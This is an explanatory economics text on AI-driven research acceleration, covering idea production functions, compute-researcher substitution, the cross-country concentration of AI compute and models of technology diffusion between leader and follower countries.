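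Researchers also disagree about what counts as a task that machines can do. Many models treat AI systems as a number of identical researchers, so a larger number can always make up for lower ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, under this assumption, enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher. It therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it produces per unit of computing power. Increasing the share of tasks removes bottlenecks, while producing more research with the same computing power only adds more of what is already plentiful.

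Besides human bottlenecks, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers shortages of computing power and data, and notes that higher output could ease them by paying for more of both. This restores the loop through K, which a purely software-driven explosion would lack.

### How hard ideas are to find

The usual estimate of φ comes from historical data. Jones and Tonetti take their value of −2 from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and coauthors, which compared research effort with the resulting progress.

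Human researchers produced that history, so φ might be different for machines. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two reasons why ideas get harder to find. One is that researchers must learn more before they can contribute anything new. An AI system that can absorb far more existing knowledge than a person might escape this problem. The other is that earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries, which leaves only harder ones for machines too. φ could therefore be higher for automated research, but the second problem limits how much higher.

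If machines can fully replace researchers in AI software and φ+λ exceeds 1, better software could keep accelerating software research on a fixed stock of chips, at least until bottlenecks set in. Here λ is the exponent on the combined research effort of people and machines. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites 2024 work by Erdil and coauthors that found φ+λ could exceed 1, though the evidence was mixed and differed between areas of software.

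### How well computing power replaces researchers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure one of those bottlenecks. AI research needs both thinking, which AI can increasingly supply, and experiments, which use computing power. A fixed number of chips needn't hold back an explosion if careful thinking can replace many of the experiments. But if every idea needs a large experiment to test it, a shortage of chips would soon limit how much more automated thinkers could contribute.

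The data consist of 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more a company responds by buying extra computing power per employee, the easier it presumably is to substitute computing power for researchers. By this measure the elasticity of substitution is about 2.6, so the two are good substitutes.

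But AI models also grew, so testing an idea at close to full scale required more computing power. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis using the number of large experiments instead of computing power. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity was about zero, which implies that more thinking without more experiments would produce no progress.

If the elasticity is above 1, a software explosion requires φ+λ to exceed 1, which is at least plausible. If it is below 1, φ alone must exceed 1. Research by a constant number of people would then already have been enough for an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

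The data can't settle which estimate is right. The authors had a figure for the split between research and training for only one company in one year, and they applied it to all four companies in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments each company could run never changed, so the estimate of zero could be badly wrong. The first estimate rests on somewhat better data, but it ignores the growing size of the models.

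Both estimates are also based on small changes in how companies used people and chips before AI did much research. They may not hold for a company with millions of automated researchers. The elasticity probably differs between fields too. Mathematical proofs need no laboratory, so computing power can take over more of the work in mathematics than in a field where each result depends on a clinical trial.

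### How much research AI does now

In 2025, Whitfill and Wu gave AlphaEvolve as an example of AI speeding up its own development. Discoveries by this Google DeepMind system cut the training time of language models by 1%. The effects at leading companies now appear much larger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

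METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

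The doubling is in dA/dt, the left-hand side of the idea production function, for one kind of technology. The 80% estimate suggests that machines already contribute a lot to that research, which is relevant to β. The lack of visible bottlenecks is weak evidence against a very low elasticity, at least for now. None of this determines φ, because research inputs were rising too. A benchmark score also has no natural unit, so gaining twice as many points a year need not mean that A is growing twice as fast.

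Faster work on some tasks can also give a misleading impression of β. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, applies the weak-link argument to Anthropic's gains in writing code. If researchers spend half their time on other work, and each result needs a fixed amount of that work, even instant coding can at most double their results. The amount of code a company writes can therefore rise much more than its rate of progress.

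The loop through the whole economy also depends on σ and α, neither of which METR's assessment measures. Anthropic could double the pace at which its models improve while national output barely changes, if the models mainly get better at tasks that were never the bottleneck. AI research would then be accelerating on its existing budget and investors' money, with little of the extra output that pays for more machines in the derivation.

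## When research capital sits in a few countries

If one country has most of the world's research machines, it will also produce most of the new ideas, and the income from those ideas can pay for more machines. Other countries may still grow just as fast, but that depends on how they can use foreign ideas. A two-country model is enough to show why.

### A leader, a follower and a spillover share

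Let A_L be the stock of ideas that the leader has made and A_F the stock that the follower has made. Researchers in each country build on all of their own country's ideas and on a share ψ of the other country's:

dA_L/dt = R_L (A_L + ψA_F)^φ

dA_F/dt = R_F (A_F + ψA_L)^φ

For now, λ is 1. Adding the two countries' stocks assumes that they never discover the same thing, so the model overstates what a follower gains by reinventing what the leader already has.

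In an example with fully endogenous growth (φ = 1), the leader has ten times the follower's research input, with R_L = 0.10 and R_F = 0.01. If no ideas cross the border, the leader grows at 10% a year and the follower at 1%. If all ideas cross, both countries build on the same stock and grow at 11% a year.

If ψ is 0.2 and the countries start with equal stocks, the leader initially grows at 12% and the follower at 1.2%. The follower's stock therefore shrinks relative to the leader's, which makes the inflow of ideas from abroad larger relative to the follower's own stock and raises its growth rate. The follower grows at 3% when its stock is 10% of the leader's, and at 6% when it is 4%. At about 2.2%, the ratio stops falling because the follower grows at 10.04%, the rate to which the leader has by then slowed.

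The long-run results for other values of ψ are:

| ψ | Leader's growth | Follower's growth | Follower's own ideas, relative to the leader's | All ideas the follower can use, relative to the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | falls toward zero | falls toward zero |
| 0.01 | 10.00% | 10.00% | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 10.04% | 10.04% | 2.2% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 10.27% | 10.27% | 5.4% | 54% |
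| 1 | 11% | 11% | 10% | 100% |

Even a spillover share of 1% produces a shared growth rate, although the gap in levels is then enormous. The shared rate depends only on ideas flowing from the leader to the follower. Without that flow, the follower would grow at only 1%, even if its own ideas still reached the leader. Removing the flow from follower to leader would change almost nothing in the table.

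The last two columns can mean very different incomes. At ψ = 0.2, a follower that can use foreign ideas in its factories and offices has a relative technology level, a, of 22%. If foreign ideas help only its researchers, a is 2.2%, although its growth rate is the same.

But this depends on research inputs staying constant. If the leader doubled its R to 0.20, the follower's own stock would settle at about 1% of the leader's instead of 2.2%. If the leader kept adding machines indefinitely and the follower added none, the ratio would not settle.

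### Learning from ideas and producing with them

With φ below 1, the growth of research inputs matters more than their size. If φ is 0.5 and the leader's research input grows at 5% a year, its technology grows at 5%/(1 − 0.5), or 10%. If the follower's research input grows at 1% and it has no access to foreign ideas, its technology would grow at 2%.

Suppose foreign ideas help the follower's researchers, but its firms can't produce with them. In time, nearly all the ideas its researchers build on come from the leader. The follower's own research input then adds 1% to the growth of its output of ideas, and the leader's progress adds half of 10%, for a total of 6% a year. Foreign ideas have tripled the follower's growth rate, but the ratio of its technology to the leader's still halves in less than 20 years.

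In general, if n_L and n_F are the growth rates of the two research inputs,

leader's growth = n_L + φ × leader's growth

follower's growth = n_F + φ × leader's growth

The difference between the two growth rates is n_L − n_F, here four percentage points, and does not depend on ψ. A larger spillover share puts the follower on a higher path, but the paths still separate at 4% a year, even if the follower's researchers can read everything the leader's researchers write.

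If the follower's firms can use foreign ideas directly in production, the technology they use is A_F + ψA_L. The second term grows at 10% whatever the follower's researchers do, and eventually it makes up nearly the whole sum. Both countries then grow at 10%, and a settles at 0.2.

| What foreign ideas help with | Growth of the follower's own ideas | Growth of the technology its firms use |
|---|---|---|
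| Nothing | 2% | 2% |
| Research only | 6% | 6% |
| Production only | 2% | 10% |
| Both | 6% | 10% |

So help with research is neither necessary nor sufficient for a shared growth rate when research inputs grow at different speeds. Patents on the leader's inventions come close to the research-only case if the follower's firms can't get licenses. Renting a finished AI model over the internet is closer to the production-only case, because a firm can use the model without learning how to build one. But the follower's own ideas still shrink relative to the leader's, so losing access would do it more harm the later it happened.

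The distinction also matters more than how concentrated research is. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's research input, both inputs grow at 5%, and φ and ψ are 0.5 and 0.2. Both countries grow at 10%, even in the research-only case, and the follower's own ideas settle at about 5% of the leader's. Very unequal research therefore creates a gap in levels rather than growth rates, as long as the inequality doesn't keep increasing.

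A follower country that does no research grows as fast as the leader forever if its firms can produce with a fifth of the leader's ideas. If only researchers can use foreign ideas, the country doesn't grow, because it has no researchers.

When φ is negative, past ideas hinder research, so foreign ideas would only slow the follower's researchers, who would do best to ignore them. At φ = −2, Jones's estimate for the US economy, the follower would then grow at 0.33% and the leader at 1.67%. If the follower uses foreign ideas directly in production, both countries still grow at the same rate, 1.67%.

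Researchers disagree about which case is realistic for AI. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) argues that poor countries will catch up quickly only if growth comes from ideas they can copy for free, and predicts that much of the early gain will instead take the form of expensive machines. Imam and Temple put more weight on the capacity to use new knowledge productively than on access to AI, and note that a technology can spread widely without productivity converging. Both arguments suggest that, in the model, the share of ideas usable in production may be smaller than the share people can read about.

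### When income pays for the research

So far the growth of research inputs has come from outside the model. If machines do research, that growth depends partly on each country's income, and so on the distinction between learning and producing.

This example applies the loop from the one-country model, where capital has a weight of β in research and people have the rest, to two countries. φ is 0.25 and both populations grow at 1%. When people do all the research, both countries grow at 1.33%. If the leader automates half of its research, meaning its β rises to 0.5, and the follower automates none, the leader's growth rises to 4%. If foreign ideas help only the follower's researchers, the follower's growth rises to 2%, so automation in one country makes both grow faster, but at different rates. If the follower's firms can use the leader's ideas, the follower also grows at 4%.

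If the follower also raises its β to 0.5, both countries grow at 4% even in the research-only case. The follower may still have far fewer machines than the leader, because it is poorer or started later, but its stock now grows at the same rate. Automating less of its research can therefore do a country more lasting damage than owning fewer machines.

These rates exist only while the loop's strength is below 1 (here it is two thirds). If growth in the leading country keeps accelerating, there is no steady rate to share. But if a follower's firms can immediately use a share ψ of the leader's ideas, its technology level relative to the leader's never falls below ψ, however fast the leader grows. Immediate access is a strong assumption, because a delay of a few years leaves the follower much further behind when the frontier is accelerating.

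### Why research gathers in one country

The model also takes the split of research between countries as given. In Grossman and Helpman's *Hysteresis in the Trade Pattern* (1990), firms decide where to do research, and a small head start can be enough to bring all of it to one country.

The two countries in Grossman and Helpman's model have workforces of the same size and differ only in how much research they have already done. Workers can invent new products, manufacture existing ones, or make a traditional good that requires no research. The more products a country has invented, the fewer workers it needs to invent another, but inventions made abroad don't help. This means φ is 1 and ψ is 0.

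Suppose country A has invented 100 products, country B has invented 80, and wages are equal. A new product earns the same profit on the world market wherever its inventor lives, but inventing it takes 25% more labor in B. Investors therefore pay for research only in A. That adds to A's knowledge, which makes research in B an even worse investment. There is also an equilibrium in which both countries innovate at the same rate, but it is unstable. If one country briefly innovates slightly faster, the two diverge permanently.

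Wages can slow this process. If newly invented products take up a large enough share of consumer spending, which must be more than half, all the leader's workers end up researching or making those products, and its wages rise above the follower's. Cheaper labor may then keep some research going in the follower for a while, but the leader's knowledge grows faster and the follower's research eventually stops. If the products take up less than half of spending, wages stay equal, and trade lets workers in both countries buy the same things even though one country's technology has stopped improving.

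A government can reverse the outcome by subsidizing research. If wages are equal, a follower with a quarter of the leader's knowledge must pay more than three quarters of the cost of research to make it cheaper at home than in the leader's laboratories. Once the follower has overtaken the leader, it can end the subsidy and the new pattern will persist. Grossman and Helpman doubt that the policy would usually make the follower's people better off, because it moves research to a country where researchers know less, and that country pays for the subsidy but shares the benefits with everyone who buys the products.

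The argument depends on knowledge staying in the country that produces it. In other work, Grossman and Helpman assumed that all researchers draw on one world pool of knowledge. A country's research history then has no lasting effect, and the country where skilled people are relatively abundant ends up doing relatively more of the research. They expected reality to lie between these two cases.

Devereux and Lapham (1993), in *The Stability of Economics Integration and Endogenous Growth*, found the same instability in Rivera-Batiz and Romer's model of trade without flows of ideas. In that model, trade leaves the number of researchers unchanged only if the countries are identical. With almost any difference between them, one country ends up doing all the research and the other only manufactures.

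Concentrating research in one country doesn't necessarily slow world growth. Devereux and Lapham find that if the two countries are alike, the world grows faster with all research in one place than either country did on its own, because researchers who can't read foreign work are more productive when they are all in the same country. If the countries differ in human capital, the world still grows faster than the slower country did alone, but perhaps not faster than the other did.

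### Research capital that can move

In these models, researchers stay in their own country, and hiring more of them takes workers away from factories. Chip owners, by contrast, can install their chips abroad, and a country can add chips without using up its workforce. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that extra computing power increasingly works like extra staff, since it lets a country run more AI researchers and more experiments at once.

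Suppose that machines do all the research, their owners can put them in either country, and a new idea is worth the same wherever it comes from. Owners will install the next machine wherever it yields more ideas. If λ is 1 and φ is positive, that is always the country whose researchers have more ideas to build on, so every machine goes to the leader, with no wages to slow this down.

Crowding can stop it. If λ is below 1, each extra machine in the leading country adds less than the one before. Owners then spread machines out until one more would be equally productive in both countries:

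R_F/R_L = (follower's usable ideas / leader's usable ideas)^(φ/(1−λ))

With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.75, the exponent is 2, so a follower with half as many usable ideas as the leader gets a quarter as many machines. It then discovers less, its relative stock of ideas falls, and it attracts even fewer machines. At ψ = 0.2, this continues until the follower has about 7% as many machines as the leader, no matter how small the original lead was.

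If ψ is above one third, the same process runs in reverse. The follower's researchers can use so much of the leader's work that they gain more from being uncrowded than they lose by being behind, and even a large head start disappears. This tipping point is very sensitive to crowding (φ is again 0.5):

| λ | Spillover share above which research evens out | Follower's machines relative to the leader's, if ψ = 0.2 |
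|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | equal |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 7% |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.03% |
| 1 | no value below 1 | none |

A higher φ also raises the tipping point. With φ at 0.8, Jones's figure for computer chips, and λ at 0.75, the tipping point is about 0.52. If φ is zero or negative, a head start attracts no machines. So the case for self-reinforcing concentration is stronger in fields like chips than in the economy as a whole.

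Work on regions within an economy also finds that spillovers over longer distances can spread research out. *Innovation, Spillovers and Economic Geography* (Gaspar and Osawa, 2025) models two regions between which researchers can move. Freer trade gathers researchers in one region if they learn mainly from people in their own region. If they learn mainly from the other region, freer trade first gathers them and can then disperse them, because firms in the smaller region can use the larger one's knowledge without its congestion.

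That condition is demanding because it requires knowledge from the other region to count for more than knowledge at home, which would mean a ψ above 1 in the two-country model. The tipping points in the table are lower because crowding also discourages concentration. In *The Core-Periphery Model and Endogenous Growth*, cheaper trade in goods tends to concentrate activity, while easier exchange of information makes an even distribution more stable, though the two are usually grouped together as integration.

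Expensive electricity or a shortage of building sites in the leading country would work like crowding, since each additional machine there would cost more. The movement of human researchers has the opposite effect, because the country with the machines also attracts the people who know how to use them. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026) that many Chinese AI researchers work in the United States partly because they get much more computing power there.

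The rapid growth of computing power makes it easier for a country to catch up in machines than in knowledge. Juniewicz and You (2026) report in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at that rate, the latest year's purchases would make up 60% of all the computing power ever sold. At that rate, a country with 10% of the total would raise its share to 22% in a year by buying 30% of the chips sold. An old lead in chips therefore matters little unless the leader keeps buying. The knowledge gained from using the chips lasts longer, so a follower with equal machines could still have less productive research.

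### Where the computing power is

Nobody publishes R by country. The closest figures are for AI computing power, mostly from Epoch AI, and they measure different things:

| Measure | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that ended up in each country since 2022 | Location | 72% | about 10% |
| Chips newly acquired in the first half of 2026 | Location | 78% | not reported separately |
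| Performance of known AI clusters, May 2025 | Location | about 75% | 15% |
| Chips held at the end of 2025 | Ownership | 71% for five American companies alone | not comparable |

The top two rows come from customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so trade data show where they go next, and Epoch AI adds the chips that China makes for itself. The 2026 figure comes from *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* by the Taiwanese reporter 何映辰 (2026), who also reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. Its share of computing power is much lower because it relies more on weaker chips.

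The cluster figures come from a database of individual sites. Epoch AI found that Germany, Japan and France, which once led in conventional supercomputers, had only marginal roles. China's share is 15% in that database and 10% in the customs data, but the methods differ, so the gap doesn't show a decline. A Federal Reserve (2026) note that uses similar data treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds and omits China from its chart of planned expansion because too little is known about Chinese projects.

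Counts of the largest data centers are even less complete. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that China has three of the 60 or so largest sites running or under construction in July 2026. But all 60 or so sites together correspond to only about 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power.

Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. Its range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. This may be one reason estimates of the American lead differ. Wang puts it at roughly seven to one and Parrack at about nine to one, while the customs shares imply about seven to one.

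The five companies in the ownership figure are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that they held only 63% in early 2024. The estimate comes from its *AI Chip Owners* database, which assigns a chip to its owner even if the chip is abroad or another company rents it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use, so most of it is counted under Microsoft, Amazon or another cloud company. The estimates for Chinese owners leave out smuggled chips.

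Location and ownership can differ a great deal. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records which ones each country holds. Companies based in Switzerland are linked to nine of them, but only one is located in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies are linked to one element, while four are located in Vietnam, including foreign-owned chip assembly and testing.

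The two-country model depends on who learns from the research, which neither measure quite captures. If an American company runs experiments in a Norwegian data center, the results go to the company's researchers, who may all be in California. Building more data centers in follower countries might therefore disperse the chips without dispersing the ideas. Researchers in a country with few chips can also rent computing power from abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many of the systems it counts are available remotely, so their location doesn't determine who uses them.

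Much of this computing power is used for things other than research, such as answering users' questions and choosing advertisements. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading AI developers, though their share is growing. Research could therefore be more concentrated than the national shares suggest if a few American companies do most of it, or less concentrated if Chinese companies devote more of their chips to research.

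Even with perfect data on shares, we couldn't tell whether growth rates will diverge. The United States has 78% of new computing power, which is more than its share since 2022, so its lead is widening for now. But if its share of new chips stayed at 78%, its share of the total would rise to 78% and stop. Research inputs would then grow equally fast in the United States and in the rest of the world taken together. A follower's research input grows more slowly forever only if its share keeps shrinking toward zero.

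The closest thing to evidence of such a decline concerns Chinese chip production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. A fall from 4% to 1% would mean that Nvidia's annual growth factor was about twice Huawei's. But this is a projection for one company over two years, and China also imports chips and rents computing power abroad.

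## How fast ideas must spread to keep growth rates together

In the models so far, foreign ideas reach the follower either immediately or never. In practice they take years, and a delay that leaves a follower slightly behind when the leader grows at 2% a year can leave it far behind at 20%. How far behind it ends up depends on whether a country learns faster as it falls further behind.

How fast ideas must spread differs greatly under three simple laws of diffusion. Each law takes the leader's growth rate, g, as given and yields the follower's relative technology level, a. In all three, the follower's firms can produce with any idea that arrives. Growth rates here are continuously compounded, so growth of 20% adds about 22% over a year.

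### Three laws of diffusion

Two of the laws come from *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966), a short paper about education. Nelson and Phelps observed that better-educated American farmers adopted new methods earlier. These farmers could judge the advice in farm journals for themselves, while a less educated farmer was wise to wait until a friend had profited from the method. Nelson and Phelps therefore distinguished the best technology known from the technology in use, and proposed two rules for how the second follows the first. Later economists applied these rules to countries, treating the leader's technology as the best known.

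Under the first law, proportional catch-up, the follower closes a fraction μ of the remaining distance each year:

dA_F/dt = μ(A_L − A_F)

Dividing by A_F gives the follower's growth rate, μ(1/a − 1). The follower keeps pace when this equals g, which happens at

a = μ/(μ + g)

Howitt's model gave the same formula. The follower's growth rate has no upper limit. It is μ when the follower has half the leader's technology and 99μ when the follower has a hundredth, so there is always some technology gap at which the follower grows as fast as the leader.

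The second law is logistic catch-up, which Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compare with the first. The follower's growth rate is

h + c(1 − a)

where h is the growth it achieves through its own innovation and c is the speed of catch-up. Setting this equal to g gives

a = 1 − (g − h)/c

Falling behind still speeds up the follower's growth, but only up to a rate of h + c. If the leader grows faster than that, the follower never matches its growth rate, and a falls toward zero.

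The third law is a fixed lag, in which the follower always has the technology that the leader had τ (tau) years ago. The leader's technology has since grown by a factor of e^(gτ), so

a = e^(−gτ)

The follower's long-run growth rate then equals the leader's for any finite lag.

| Law | Long-run level of a | Leader grows at 2% | Leader grows at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional catch-up, μ = 0.05 | μ/(μ + g) | 0.71 | 0.20 |
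| Logistic catch-up, c = 0.05 and h = 0 | 1 − (g − h)/c | 0.60 | no steady level; the follower's growth stays below 5% |
| Fixed lag, τ = 20 years | e^(−gτ) | 0.67 | 0.02 |

At 2% growth, the three laws would be hard to tell apart in data. At 20%, proportional catch-up leaves the follower with ten times as much technology as the fixed lag does, even though both have an average delay of 20 years. Under proportional catch-up, the follower's technology is a weighted average of all the leader's past technology levels. When the frontier moves fast, the most recent levels are far higher than the rest and raise the average. As g rises from 2% to 20%, the follower's distance behind the leader shrinks from about 17 years to 8, even if no one does anything to speed up diffusion.

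Nelson and Phelps preferred proportional catch-up because they thought it unreasonable for the lag to be independent of how profitable the unused techniques are. Faster progress makes those techniques more valuable, so firms should adopt them sooner. But proportional catch-up does not account for tasks that take a fixed time however profitable they are. Nelson and Phelps suggested a model that combines the two rules, so that adoption would depend on both a technique's profitability and how long it has existed.

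The laws also imply different catch-up times if the leader stops. A follower with a fixed six-month lag catches up in six months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a race between two AI powers in which the follower closes a fraction of the gap each month and also does its own research. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, so in this model a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, and without its own research it would never fully do so.

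### What copying costs

Each law summarizes how the cost of copying changes with a country's distance from the leader. In Barro and Sala-i-Martin's *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (1995, published as an article in 1997), followers catch up because copying is cheaper than inventing over some range. They can copy the easiest ideas first, so as they approach the leader only the hard ones remain, and the higher cost of copying these slows them down.

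Suppose a follower spends a constant amount p on copying for each product it already makes, and that copying one more product costs

η a^σ

Here η (eta) sets the overall cost and σ is how quickly the cost rises as the follower approaches the leader (σ is no longer the exponent on ideas in production). The follower's growth rate is p divided by this cost, and it keeps pace with the leader when

a = (p/(ηg))^(1/σ)

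If the leader grows ten times as fast, the follower has to fall back until copying costs a tenth as much. How far it falls depends on σ. A follower that had 60% of the leader's technology at 2% growth would end up with 19% if σ is 2, 6% if σ is 1 and 0.6% if σ is one half. But copying always becomes cheap enough at some distance for the follower to match the leader's growth rate, as it does under proportional catch-up.

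To get the logistic law, Benhabib and Spiegel change the cost to η/(1 − a). This cost also rises as the follower approaches the leader, but it never falls below η, even for a country very far behind. A fixed budget therefore limits the speed of copying to p/η, which is c.

So it matters whether copying becomes almost free for a country that is far enough behind, and there are two reasons to doubt that it does. First, the newest methods may not suit a poor country. Benhabib and Spiegel cite work by Basu and Weil in which frontier technology is designed for economies with much more capital per worker, so a distant follower can't use it until it has invested more. Second, people often learn a technique by watching someone who has already adopted it, and a country with few adopters offers few chances to do so. Under the logistic law, diffusion therefore adds most to a when the follower is halfway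 to the frontier, and less when it has nearly caught up or barely started.

The two laws are points on a spectrum. Benhabib and Spiegel write the follower's growth rate as

h + (c/s)(1 − a^s)

where s = −1 gives proportional catch-up and s = 1 gives the logistic law. For any s above zero, the follower's growth has a ceiling of h + c/s, so a fast enough leader will leave it behind. If s is negative there is no ceiling. In the borderline case, as s approaches zero, the steady level is e^(−(g−h)/c). With h at zero, that is exactly what a fixed lag of 1/c years would give. Their own estimates favor the logistic law.

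In all these models, the leader's growth doesn't depend on how easily others copy. Barro and Sala-i-Martin point out that when intellectual property rights are poorly defined, leaders have too little incentive to invent and followers have too much incentive to copy. Faster diffusion could then raise a partly by slowing the leader, which does little for the follower. In Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti's *Catchup and Fallback through Innovation and Imitation*, imitation is also more productive the further a country is from the frontier. Some countries choose to catch up only part of the way, and others that were closer let themselves fall back, because imitating takes fewer resources than inventing. A persistent gap in levels can therefore be a choice, and doesn't prove that something is blocking the flow of ideas.

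### Holding a country's relative position

Suppose the leader's growth rises from 2% to 20% and the follower wants to keep its relative level. Rearranging the three formulas shows what it needs:

- Under proportional catch-up, μ must equal g × a/(1 − a), so it has to rise tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5. The follower would then close half its distance to a stationary frontier in 1.4 years instead of 14.
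- Under logistic catch-up, c must equal (g − h)/(1 − a). With no innovation of its own, the follower again needs a tenfold increase, from 0.05 to 0.5.
- With a fixed lag, g × τ must stay the same, so the lag has to shrink from 20 years to two.

In each case, the speed of diffusion has to rise in proportion to the leader's growth. Domestic innovation can replace some of this diffusion. If the follower's own research contributed growth of 10% a year, a c of 0.25 would be enough under the logistic law.

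Merely sharing the leader's growth rate takes much less. Any positive μ is enough, as is any finite lag, and the logistic law requires only that c + h be above 20%. But with a lag of 50 years and growth of 20%, the follower has about 1/22,000 of the leader's technology, though its own technology still improves 55-fold every 20 years.

Speeding up diffusion also brings a larger benefit when the frontier grows faster. Under proportional catch-up, a 1% rise in μ raises a by g/(μ + g) percent. With μ at 0.05, the increase is 0.29% when the leader grows at 2% and 0.8% when it grows at 20%. Nelson and Phelps drew the same conclusion about education. In their model, education's only benefit is that it helps people adopt new techniques, so the benefit grows with the speed of the frontier and would vanish if the frontier stood still.

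Education is a slow way to get a tenfold increase, though. Nelson and Phelps thought it unrealistic that more schooling would shorten the lag immediately. In *Catching Up and Falling Behind*, Stokey (2012) compares subsidizing skills with lowering barriers to foreign technology, such as tariffs, taxes and capital controls. Lowering the barriers accelerates growth much more effectively in Stokey's simulations. Skills take time to build, and people don't produce while they study, whereas an inflow of technology raises output immediately and makes further investment more worthwhile.

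The μ of 0.05 in these examples also need not apply to every kind of idea. Gan uses 0.106 a month for AI capabilities, or about 1.28 a year. At that speed, a follower could stay at 71% of the leader's technology level even if the leader grew at 51% a year. But Gan chose the figure to reproduce a scenario in which the follower takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped advancing, so it is an assumption about AI developers rather than a measurement. It also covers only AI capabilities, and a country's factories and hospitals may take much longer to catch up than its AI models.

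### The first years after a jump in growth

When the leader's growth jumps to 20%, the follower at first keeps growing at 2%, because under proportional catch-up its growth depends only on a, which hasn't changed yet. As the leader pulls away, the follower has more to copy and its growth rises. The difference between a and its new long-run level shrinks at a rate of μ + g, here 25% a year, so half the adjustment takes about 2.8 years.

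The table follows all three laws from their long-run levels at 2% growth, with the same speeds as before:

| Years after the leader speeds up | Proportional: follower's growth | a | Logistic: follower's growth | a | Fixed lag: follower's growth | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.71 | 2% | 0.60 | 2% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 9.4% | 0.35 | 3.7% | 0.26 | 2% | 0.27 |
| 10 | 15.6% | 0.24 | 4.4% | 0.12 | 2% | 0.11 |
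| 20 | 19.6% | 0.20 | 4.9% | 0.03 | jumps to 20% | 0.02 |
| 40 | 20% | 0.20 | 5% | 0.001 | 20% | 0.02 |

Of the two followers, only the one with the fixed lag will eventually grow as fast as the leader. Data from the first 20 years would suggest otherwise, because that follower seems not to benefit at all, while the one with logistic catch-up has more than doubled its growth rate. After ten years, their relative levels are almost identical.

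None of these followers loses anything in absolute terms. After ten years, the follower with proportional catch-up has twice the technology it would have had if the leader had kept growing at 2%, and the one with logistic catch-up has about 17% more than it would have had. The follower with a fixed lag has the same technology either way, because it is still receiving ideas from before the jump.

### When the leader keeps accelerating

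If the loop from ideas to research capital and back has a strength above 1, the leader's growth rate keeps rising instead of jumping once. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) begins with countries that don't trade or share technology, and whose growth rates rise in proportion to their output. If the larger of two countries is on course to reach infinite output in 20 years, a country half its size would take 40 years. When the larger country reaches infinite output, the smaller country's output has only doubled.

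One objection to this argument, which Forethought finds fairly convincing, is that other countries can copy the leader's technology. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. This assumes that technology would otherwise spread fast enough for other countries to keep up with an accelerating leader, which it can't do if the speed of diffusion is fixed.

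Suppose the leader's technology is proportional to

(T − t)^(−k)

where t is the current date and T is the date at which the formula becomes infinite. The leader's growth rate is then k/(T − t). With k = 2, it is 10% when 20 years are left, 20% when ten are left and 200% when one is left.

Under proportional catch-up, the leader's technology eventually becomes so much larger than the follower's that the follower adds close to μA_L a year. Adding up amounts that grow like (T − t)^(−k) gives a total that grows like (T − t)^(−(k−1)), provided k is above 1. The follower's growth rate therefore approaches (k − 1)/(T − t), and the ratio of the two growth rates tends to

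(k − 1)/k

The result does not depend on μ, the speed at which the follower learns. With k = 2, the follower eventually grows half as fast as the leader, and a falls to zero. If k is 1 or less, the ratio of the follower's growth rate to the leader's also falls to zero.

The next table uses k = 2, a μ of 0.05 and a fixed lag of 20 years, with a follower that has trailed the leader along this path from the start:

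| Years left | Leader's growth | Proportional: follower's growth | a | Fixed lag: follower's growth | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 7.4% | 0.40 | 5% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 20% | 13.6% | 0.27 | 6.7% | 0.11 |
| 5 | 40% | 25% | 0.17 | 8% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 200% | 110% | 0.04 | 9.5% | 0.002 |

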